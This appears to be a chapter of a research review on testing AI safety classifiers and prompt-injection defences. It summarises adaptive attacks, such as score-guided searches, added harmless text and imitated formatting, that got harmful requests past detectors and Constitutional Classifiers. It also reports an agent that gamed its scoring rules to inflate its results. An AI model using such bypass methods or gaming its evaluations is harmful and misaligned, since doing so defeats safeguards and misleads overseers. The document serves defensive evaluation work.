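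Test prompts do end up in some classifiers' training data. When Górski and colleagues audited their own training data, they found 899 of the 900 items of a public Polish safety benchmark in it and stopped using that benchmark as a test. A classifier can also inherit exposure to test prompts from the language model it is built on. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's paper on its own detector, describes it as almost certain that any detector built on a modern language model has been exposed in this way to the well-known public collections of prompt-injection attacks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some of the four public base models it tested could reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers that were not in their input.

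Oblakov and colleagues tested how much overlap with the training data inflated their classifier's score on one English benchmark. They found 21.3% of the benchmark's prompts in their training data, even though they had tried to remove them. When they dropped the exact matches from the test, the F1 on prompts went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing everything that shared at least half its wording with a training text lowered it only to 0.809. Their classifier evidently didn't owe its score on this benchmark to memorised prompts. But the check can't detect translated or disguised copies, and it provides no evidence about Qwen3Guard.

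A classifier can also become familiar with a style of prompt without having seen the test items. The reworded jailbreak in Bassani and Sanchez's study is better evidence for this than Young's comparison, because only the wording around the harmful requests changed, while the requests and their labels stayed the same. A tester could separate the possible explanations for Young's result by rewording the public prompts without changing what each one requests, how openly it does so, or its label. If Qwen3Guard failed on the reworded prompts, familiarity with the benchmark would be the likely cause. For now, different labels and better disguises could account for much of the remaining fall, and the share due to contamination is unknown.

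Collections with the same general purpose can also give very different results for the same classifier. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99% of Bassani and Sanchez's unaltered harmful prompts but only 21.8% of Young's. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks collected from the internet, so the two figures measure detection of different kinds of prompts, and neither is the classifier's general detection rate.

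A classifier's accuracy can also depend on how the surrounding software formats the prompt. Young tried seven prompt formats and found that ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

### Classifiers that answer instead of judging

Two of the classifiers in Young's test sometimes replied to a prompt as a chatbot would. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some replies contained harmful material, including scripts for manipulating people and complete disinformation articles. Others were harmless, such as one that role-played a customer-service agent. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

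Young suggests that such classifiers retain some behavior of the chat models they were built from, and calls answering a prompt instead of classifying it worse than an ordinary miss because the safeguard itself produces harmful content. That is true if the content reaches anyone, but in most systems software extracts the verdict from the classifier's output and the user never sees the rest. The practical danger then depends on how the software handles a missing verdict. If it treats the prompt as safe, the prompt gets through, and if it blocks the prompt, the only possible harm is a false alarm.

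Developers can prevent a classifier from answering a text instead of judging it by restricting its output. The classifier that Oblakov and colleagues built produces a single token, which a developer can limit to "safe" or "unsafe". Testers also need a rule for replies without a verdict. Oblakov and colleagues grade each classifier only on the texts for which it gives a usable verdict, and report missing verdicts separately. Readers need both results because a classifier that often failed to give a verdict could still have a low error rate.

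### Prompts that do not respond to the classifier

The prompts in a fixed collection are set before the test starts and do not change in response to the classifier, whereas a real attacker whose text is blocked can try another. Bassani and Sanchez's results show how much an attacker can gain by choosing among existing templates. On average, a published jailbreak template got 10% of the harmful prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, but for each of the 100 prompts, at least one of the 84 templates worked. An attacker who could see which texts passed could therefore have got every prompt through simply by trying the templates in turn.

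The study's most prominent figure is the 44.5% average rate at which it reports that a single added token deceived the models. The study found those tokens by searching against each model separately, so the figure comes from an adaptive attack rather than from stored prompts.

Bassani and Sanchez therefore claim only "negative predictive power" for their tests. A classifier that fails on blunt requests with a few typing errors has a weakness that anyone can exploit, but passing shows only that it handled those particular texts, and an attacker can write others.

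## Tests with attacks adapted to the classifier

Testers use adaptive attacks to find weaknesses that stored prompts miss. They design or optimise these attacks against the defence under test. To do this, they learn how the defence works, look for what it is likely to fail to catch, and change their search whenever they stop making progress.

A defence should withstand an attacker who knows its design. Nasr and colleagues trace this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. It matters for classifiers because a developer has to settle on a classifier before releasing it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like.

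### How misleading gradients made weak defences look strong

Machine-learning researchers learned this lesson from image classifiers, which could mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. Many researchers proposed defences, but according to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

Some of these defences had seemed strong because they made the gradient useless to the tester. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the picture to the classifier. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, however, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the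 gradient as if that step weren't there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such gradients "obfuscated" in a 2018 paper, and warned in its title that they give a false sense of security.

The same thing can happen with a text classifier that computes a number z and converts it to a score s with the logistic function. The gradient of s with respect to z is

s × (1 − s).

The gradient of s with respect to z is 0.25 when z is 0, but only about 0.000000002 when z is 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, s then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0, so an attack that tries to lower s gets no guidance on the texts that the classifier flags most confidently. The tester can fix this by lowering z instead. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passes a text whenever z is below 0, so both searches have the same goal. The rounding therefore doesn't make the classifier more secure.

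Searches that don't use gradients can also get too little feedback to improve. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested a defence that reduces the attention a main model pays to instructions planted in the material it reads. They trained language models to write such instructions, rewarding them for each success. The attacker trained against the defended model succeeded against it in only 3% of test cases, while one trained against a different defence succeeded in 10%. They suggest the first attacker had too few successes to learn from, since it succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training. An attack tuned to a defence isn't always the strongest attack on it, so a tester should also try attacks that weren't tuned to it.

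### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied the principle to twelve published defences for language models. They argued that evaluation of these defences was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier, because developers mostly reused stored attack prompts or ran a general-purpose search with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

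For each defence they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work. All the attacks repeated the same cycle: propose some texts, score them against the defended system, and use the best to propose better ones. The proposals came from gradients, from a language model trained by reward, from a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, or from more than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

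Most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates for the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Further training of the main model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
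| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | Prompt Guard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for planted instructions | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

(The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knew its design.)

The rates aren't comparable across rows because the definition of success varied by defence. For most defences, an AI agent had to carry out an instruction the attacker had planted. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the main model had to give a harmful answer, and for StruQ it had to produce a phrase the attacker chose. But Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so a lenient automatic grader can't explain them.

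On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI agents, the stored attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adaptive search. A very low rate on that benchmark is also easy to achieve. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary language model to remove suspicious instructions from whatever an agent's tools returned. This reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o from 58% to 0%. They took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

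### The results for detectors

The four detectors in the table are the closest to safeguard classifiers. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small text encoders, and Model Armor is a closed product from Google. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision. An attack counted as a success only if the agent also carried out the planted task, so attacks must have got past the detectors at least as often as the table shows.

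Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, with nothing openly harmful and no obvious attempt to override the user. According to Nasr and colleagues, a detector couldn't flag such notes without flagging many more genuine ones, and the detectors already had higher false-positive rates than the other defences. The detectors failed partly because they didn't know what the user had asked the agent to do, which determines whether a note is malicious. A classifier for weapons questions has an easier task, because a harmful request has to remain in the text in some form. The rates of 71% and above show that score-guided search works well against small encoders, but they don't predict how often it would get a harmful question past a different kind of classifier.

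On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore survive a good automated search and still have weaknesses that people can find. The comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of a large crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

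Detectors that read the main model's activations, as probes do, can fail in the same way. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, HiddenDetect, at a 5% false-positive rate. They optimised each attack both to jailbreak the main model and to look harmless to the detector, and HiddenDetect's detection rate fell almost to zero. They estimate that 78% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna, both old models, jailbroke the model and evaded the detector. Their own detector still caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it, but they designed both the detector and the attacks, so that figure needs confirmation from someone trying to prove it wrong.

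### One retrained classifier, two very different results

Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the classifier on examples of it. Nasr and colleagues conclude from research on image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones. Training on attacks gives meaningful protection only when the developer keeps generating new attacks against the classifier as it learns, and even then only against the kinds of attack used. Kanwat's retraining of Shieldstral, described earlier, is a good test of this because the same classifier went through both kinds of evaluation.

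The attack had made Shieldstral judge an added harmless passage instead of the request, so Kanwat trained it to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. If f₀ is the original classifier and a text c consists of parts p₁ to p_k, the score that the new classifier should learn to give is

target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(p₁), …, f₀(p_k)).

For example, suppose a harmful request scores 0.98 alone, the harmless passage scores 0.01, and the attack lowers the score of the combined text to 0.02. The target is the largest of the three, 0.98, so the classifier learns to score the attacked text as it would score the request alone. An ordinary text keeps its original score as its target.

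Kanwat trained the classifier on 16,250 examples, which took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card. The examples included 5,000 harmful and harmless texts, each in its original form and in two altered forms, most of which were attacked versions. The other 1,250 examples were harmless texts with similar formatting, included to teach the classifier not to flag text for its formatting alone.

The bypass rate on new forms of the attack fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. The false-positive rate on ordinary texts also fell, from 5.9% to between 5.2% and 5.3%, while recall stayed at about 47%, so extra false alarms don't explain the improvement.

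When Kanwat trained the classifier on simpler labels, just "harmful" and "harmless", the bypass rate in a similar test fell to about 1%. But the new classifier flagged only about 8% of harmless texts with harmful material added in the imitated format, while the original had flagged all of them. A test of the old attack alone would have missed this new weakness, so testers have to adapt their attacks again after every repair.

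#### What happened when the attacker could see the score

Kanwat next tried several attacks on the better of these two repairs, using harmful texts that the classifier flagged without an attack.

| Attack | Effort per text | Texts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| All known forms of the attack, plus random variants, without feedback | 684 tries | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the score | up to 300 tries | 47 of 50 |
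| The same search, adding only harmless text | up to 300 tries | 26 of 50 |
| Search guided by gradients | up to 250 steps | 20 of 20 |

In the first evaluation, the classifier stopped about 99% of the individual attacked texts, which had not been chosen by their scores. The guided search made up to 300 attempts per request, and for 94% of requests at least one attempt passed. Both figures are correct, and they differ partly because the first counts texts and the second counts requests.

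The number of attempts can't fully explain the guided search's success. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance, 300 attempts would succeed for about 97% of requests, which is close to the observed result. But 684 attempts would then succeed for nearly every request, and without feedback they succeeded for only four of 50. The guided search did much better because it used the scores to find rare combinations that worked, and because it had different material to combine.

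Every successful attempt in the guided search used a harmless passage from a set of 500 real user prompts, rather than one that Kanwat had written for the benchmark. Most of the successes also relied on the arrangement mentioned earlier, with the added text in a position that training had barely covered and the first evaluation had left out. The search without feedback tried that position too, but only with the benchmark's passages, so the position alone was rarely enough. Kanwat's results don't separate the effect of the position from that of the new passages.

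The first evaluation was fair by the usual standard, since its forgeries, passages and questions were all new to the classifier, but it tested only the variations the tester had thought of. Its estimate of 0.8–1.6% is reasonable for an attacker who tries familiar forms of the attack once, in the usual position. We can infer very little from it about an attacker who can see the score and try 300 times.

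Of the 47 texts that the full search still got through, 26 needed only well-chosen harmless text added, with no imitation of the task format. The other 21 got through only when the search used imitated formatting. Adding harmless text also worked against the original classifier, which let 35 of 50 texts through. The Wikipedia passages that She and colleagues added to harmful queries had a similar effect, but here a search picked the text that lowered the score most.

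These tests were small, and the guided search covered only one of the two training runs. Kanwat added that search and the stricter test on new passages after seeing a first round of results. The preregistered plan relied on the search without feedback. It set a target of at most 20% of texts getting through for a version of the classifier that also marks where the untrusted text begins and ends. That version met the target, letting through four of 50 texts, but it let through 34 of 50 under the guided search.

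### How much a better search can add

The strength of an adaptive test also depends on how good the search method is. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed a new search method that raised attack success against gpt-oss-safeguard-20B from 48% to 80% on 40 held-out queries at equal compute.

With so few queries, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 33–63% for the older method and 65–90% for the new one. They don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the 80% is probably a little too high, because the researchers ran the process twice and reported the method with the highest success on the test queries in each run. The best method from the other run reached 75%.

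Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By the rule that *Claudini* uses, running a text through a model once takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

operations. With 3 billion active parameters and a text of 500 tokens, which are round numbers for illustration, this comes to 3 × 10¹² operations. The budget would therefore pay for about 100,000 such passes, as much computing as the classifier needs to judge 100,000 messages of that length. Calculating a gradient takes twice as much again, so a search that did so on every pass could afford only about 33,000 passes.

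On a processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, one attack would take 50 minutes and all 40 about 33 hours. That is too slow for a casually curious person, but a determined one could easily do it on rented hardware.

To develop the new method, the agents went through 100 rounds of changes in each run, with a budget of 10¹⁵ operations on the target model per round. The total of about 10¹⁷ is a third of the budget for one final attack, though it leaves out the computing that the agents themselves used. The agents mostly recombined published methods and adjusted the settings of those methods, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new idea. The earlier rate of 48% therefore reflected poor use of known attacks as well as whatever strength the classifier had.

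### Should automated attacks be the minimum bar?

*Claudini* proposes that developers treat attacks improved by AI agents as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. It argues that claims about a defence's robustness aren't credible if the defence can't survive these attacks. The proposal would let developers who don't employ attack specialists run adaptive tests. It would also make it harder for any developer to choose, deliberately or not, an attack that their defence happens to stop.

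One objection to these tests is that any classifier will fail if the attacker searches long enough. All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed to some degree, and the attacks on Kanwat's retrained classifier together got 49 of 50 texts through. If every classifier fails, a pass mark can't help a developer choose between them. A company might also decide that the test is pointless and go back to stored prompts, where its classifier looks better.

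Nasr and colleagues ask whether someone with ample computing power can break a defence, and deliberately leave aside how hard it is to do so. They accept that computational difficulty can provide real security, as it does in cryptography, where an attack may require more computing than anyone has. But they don't think a defence deserves the same credit if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

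Showing that a classifier fails against an attacker with unlimited resources is a reasonable answer to a developer who claims it is secure against everyone. Most developers need to know, for example, whether it will stop a person who is willing to spend an evening on the attack. A classifier that takes a week to defeat is more useful than one that takes a minute, even though both eventually fail.

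The objection is therefore a good reason not to require zero successful attacks for a pass, but it gives developers little reason to skip the test. A developer can attack a classifier with a stated budget and publish the result without claiming that the classifier passed. "Survive" in *Claudini*'s proposal has no clear meaning until someone specifies that budget.

The test also needs supervision. In one of *Claudini*'s runs, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules. It lengthened the added text beyond the limit, tried many random starting points, and started new searches from earlier solutions to get around the compute limit. Its training results improved, but the gains didn't carry over to new queries, so a tester who looked only at the training results would have greatly overestimated the attack.

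Automated tests can also differ greatly in strength. In an experiment on another model, *Claudini* gave one run of an agent a library of 33 published attacks and another run only one of those attacks, plus internet access. The loss, which is lower for better attacks, fell to 0.12 with the library but only to 2.12 without it. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's claim to have run an automated adaptive test unless the developer also names the agent, the library and the budget. Since people still find attacks that programs miss, passing even a strong automated test is only a minimum requirement.

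### Success as a function of cost

A curve of attack success against the attacker's budget describes a classifier's robustness without forcing a choice between "broken" and "secure". Let A(c) be the share of harmful texts that an attacker can get past the classifier with a budget of c per text. A(c) never falls as c increases, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. A single attack success rate is one point on this curve.

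Some of Kanwat's results give two points on such a curve. They come from the searches that added only harmless text.

| Tries per text | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 6% |
| Up to 300 | 70% | 52% |

Retraining reduced the success rate of an attacker with one try by nearly four fifths, but it reduced the success rate of an attacker with 300 tries and access to the score by only about a quarter. Either result alone would give an incomplete picture of the repair. Because Kanwat reported both, a developer who knows how many tries an attacker is likely to get can better judge how much retraining would help.

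The curves for two classifiers can also cross, so no single percentage can show which is better in every case. Suppose attackers get 40% of harmful texts past classifier A with 10 tries and 50% with 10,000, while the figures for classifier B are 5% and 90%. B is much better for a service that closes accounts after a few blocked messages. A is better if attackers can download the classifier and search in private, although neither is good.

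Shilov and colleagues published full curves for their defence against planted instructions. The defence isn't a safeguard classifier, but the same measurement would work equally well for one. They had an AI agent spend 50 rounds adapting *Claudini*'s attack to the defence, then measured how much compute the attack needed to succeed on half of the test cases. For comparison, they ran the same attack on the undefended model and on a version with an older defence.

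| Benchmark | Undefended model and older defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| InjecAgent | 8.5–9.5 × 10¹⁵ operations | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The new defence made the attack about three times as expensive. On the imaginary processor used above, the time needed on AgentDojo would rise from about four minutes to ten. That is a measurable improvement, but not one that would stop a serious attacker with the model's weights. The best attack without access to the weights, by contrast, succeeded in only 10% of InjecAgent cases. The same defence could therefore be advertised with a success rate of 10% or criticised for one above 50%, depending on the attacker's access and budget. (Alexander Panfilov worked on both the defence and *Claudini*, so the attack was in expert hands, but the test wasn't independent of the defence's developers.)

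The right measure of an attack's cost depends on the attacker's access because, as explained earlier, blocked messages on a live service can cost the attacker far more than computing. Testers should also separate the one-off cost of developing an attack from the cost of using it. If development costs D and each text costs c, then n texts cost D + n × c in total, so a method that is expensive to develop can be cheap per text for an attacker with many requests.

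Published success rates are hard to compare without a common measure of attacker effort. The reward-trained attacker that Nasr and colleagues used made 160 tries for every test case, five in each of 32 sessions. Kanwat's guided search made up to 300. GCG, a widely used gradient method, makes 256,000 queries in its standard form (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise about 20 tokens.

Even a complete curve describes only the attacks that the tester tried. The curve for the best possible attacker lies on or above it, since a better method can get more texts through on the same budget. *Claudini*'s improvement from 48% to 80% came from a better method, with the same classifier and budget. A developer who publishes a curve should therefore name the attack and the date, and measure the curve again when better methods appear.

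## Robustness claims for deployed classifiers

Developers usually describe the robustness of a deployed classifier by reporting how long testers spent attacking it and the most that anyone achieved. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This result covers one group of harms, one group of testers and one version of a system that Anthropic has changed several times, so it is not a claim about attackers in general.

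### The parts of a claim

The scope of a robustness claim depends on the harm domain, the attackers, their access and effort, what counts as success, and the version of the system. The table lists these for Anthropic's claim, based on the underlying paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Part | Anthropic's claim of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
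| Attackers | Participants in a paid bounty programme |
| Access | Queries to the guarded model, plus sample questions with their grading rubrics |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries |
| Bar for success | One attack that gets answers to all eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's |
| System version | A probe and a separate classifier, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

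The time needed to break a safeguard can vary widely with the type of harm, the company and the model's release date. Davies gave examples in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Of two models released six months apart, the older took ten minutes and the newer more than seven hours.

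Davies calls time a rough measure, and a team with two years of practice is much faster than most attackers. But a thirtyfold difference between domains within one model means that a robustness claim about biological weapons is almost no guide to how the same product handles fraud, for example. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to investment in particular domains, including separate classifiers, and only slightly to more capable models. Despite these improvements, his team had broken every model it had tried.

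### Anthropic's first generation

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. The model works from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content the classifiers should allow and which they should block.

Sharma and colleagues describe the first test, a bounty programme on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for using a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

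Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this programme is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system and calibrated the totals against participants' own reports, which they say may make the figure too high. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), an average of about 26 hours for each of the 183 participants. The programme therefore mostly measured what a motivated person can do in a few working days, though some participants surely spent far longer.

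The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. A classifier that blocks that much ordinary traffic will also stop many attacks that a usable one would let through.

Sharma and colleagues excluded one submission that seemed to be a universal jailbreak, because a software fault had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. That was right for measuring the classifier, but a measurement of the deployed system should include the submission, since an attacker benefits whichever part fails. Cunningham and colleagues later drew the same lesson after finding in their own tests that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

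Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on generated jailbreak prompts, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. With the classifiers, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement. Hundreds of the generated prompts still worked, but no single technique got answers to all ten test questions. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

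The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but a margin of error around 0.38 that includes zero would also include an increase of about 0.76 points. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where the classifiers had more borderline cases to judge.

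The red-teaming result and the small rise in refusals reported in the paper's abstract come from different systems. The prototype that withstood the bounty programme refused 44% of traffic. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points with the other system, but its robustness had been tested only on generated prompts. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the improved method to the original, wider set of harms. This gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and a lower attack success rate than the prototype's on prompts from the bounty programme. However, those prompts had been written to attack the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues concede that the result may not be fully representative.

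### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed parts of the answer as input for the last question. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

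Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have responded to the attacks it saw. But the challenge ended just as participants were learning to beat it. All the successes came in the last two days, so the total of one universal jailbreak might have been higher after a second week.

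Later accounts mix up the bug bounty and the public challenge. In its 2026 post, Anthropic mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, but the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe produced none. The universal jailbreak came from the public challenge. Davies and colleagues list the bounty's $15,000 reward as the challenge's, but the challenge's top prize was $20,000.

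Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it worries most about people without scientific training. They can't check an answer and would need help with many steps, so they need a method that works reliably. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps in a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

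This argument is weaker for an attacker who already has some training. A chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer. The ten bounty questions differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 submissions answered the easiest at half detail, and four answered the hardest. Someone can therefore get dangerous help from a system that has no universal jailbreak.

### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems on the way to their final design. They began with their own implementation of the 2025 design, which has separate input and output classifiers. Next came the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more expensive, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passed on about 10% of traffic for closer inspection. In the final system, a probe does this screening and passes on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, the system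 combines the two classifiers' scores, before conversion to the 0–1 scale, as

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

They measure robustness mainly by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand red-teaming queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The rates and intervals in the table are recalculated from their counts.

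| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% |

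The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, a reduction that is easy to verify. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about 32%, less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The 87% comes from comparing the final system's 0.05% with the earlier system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points in all refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while 0.05% is the share of queries that the new classifiers flagged in a month of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, which gives the 32% drop. The two-stage system refused even less, at 0.036%, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals when it replaced that system,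 in return for an eightfold reduction in compute.

#### Could the improvement in robustness be chance?

The exchange classifier's vulnerability discovery rate was less than half that of the older design, which Cunningham and colleagues present as substantially greater robustness. The comparison is based on two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier and 13 in the older design.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding k when the expected number is λ is

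e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

The 95% interval contains every λ for which the observed count wouldn't be surprisingly high or low. For the older design's 13 vulnerabilities, it runs from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by 695 thousand queries gives 0.010–0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. For the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which gives 0.001–0.032 per thousand over 226 thousand queries. The exchange classifier's range of rates contains the older design's range.

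Intervals can overlap even when two rates really differ, so comparing the counts directly is better. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the combined queries. If the two systems were equally robust, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in it about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the older design gives about 15%. The data are compatible with either a real improvement or no improvement.

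The real uncertainty in this comparison is wider than the calculated intervals, because the queries aren't independent. One person typically develops an attack over hundreds or thousands of related queries, and a skilled participant may find several attacks.

The programme's rules also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the four old ones with their rubrics, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. It also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have led people to send more queries and so lowered the rate per query. And it paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have led people to abandon attacks that would have counted as high-risk. The relative sizes of these effects are unknown.

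Cunningham and colleagues also note that the final system had the highest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. This comparison adds very little because the 30 hours is a single value, and the minimum of 13 values will usually be lower even if the typical time is the same.

The direction of the results is still encouraging. Attackers had got past earlier classifiers by scattering a request through harmless material or disguising the answer. The exchange classifier was designed to fix these weaknesses, and there is good reason to expect it to help. But Anthropic's evidence that the new system is harder to break is much weaker than its evidence that the system uses less compute.

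#### The absence of universal jailbreaks

For the final system, no participant got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an undefended model would give. The paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that no attack produced answers "comparable in detail to an undefended model", which would still be true if someone had reached half.

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number is about three, because e^(−3) is about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar effort, which is about four months of full-time work for one person or less than two weeks for a team of ten.

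The earlier systems did worse on this measure. Participants found four attacks that got the older design to answer all eight questions at half detail, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In its post, Anthropic says that people had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation, but doesn't mention these attacks.

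Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that made the two-stage system answer all the programme's questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had by then recorded 569,000 queries. A bounty programme's failure to find such an attack is therefore poor evidence that experts with automated tools would also fail. The evidence for the final system has the same weakness, since it comes from a similar programme with about a third as many queries.

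Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its internal activations. In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks and nearly matched a classifier that uses much more compute. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to fool a probe. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against another detector of this type, it caught almost none. Anthropic's argument may hold for its own probe, but a test on stored attacks can't establish that.

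### An automated attack on two deployed systems

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated black-box attack had succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Davies and colleagues ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the universal-jailbreak bar in its bounty programme.

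The exemption from bans matters because the attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and many of them triggered the classifiers. UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. An attacker would therefore need many accounts or a way to avoid detection. The institute recommends monitoring for patterns across many queries.

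The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, far less than the rewards Anthropic offers for a universal jailbreak.

Skill was a greater obstacle. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. That aim is reasonable, but resisting those attackers is a much narrower claim than "robust", and it should appear alongside the headline figures. Attacks may also come to require less skill, since the *Claudini* experiments suggest that AI agents can already do some of the work of improving them.

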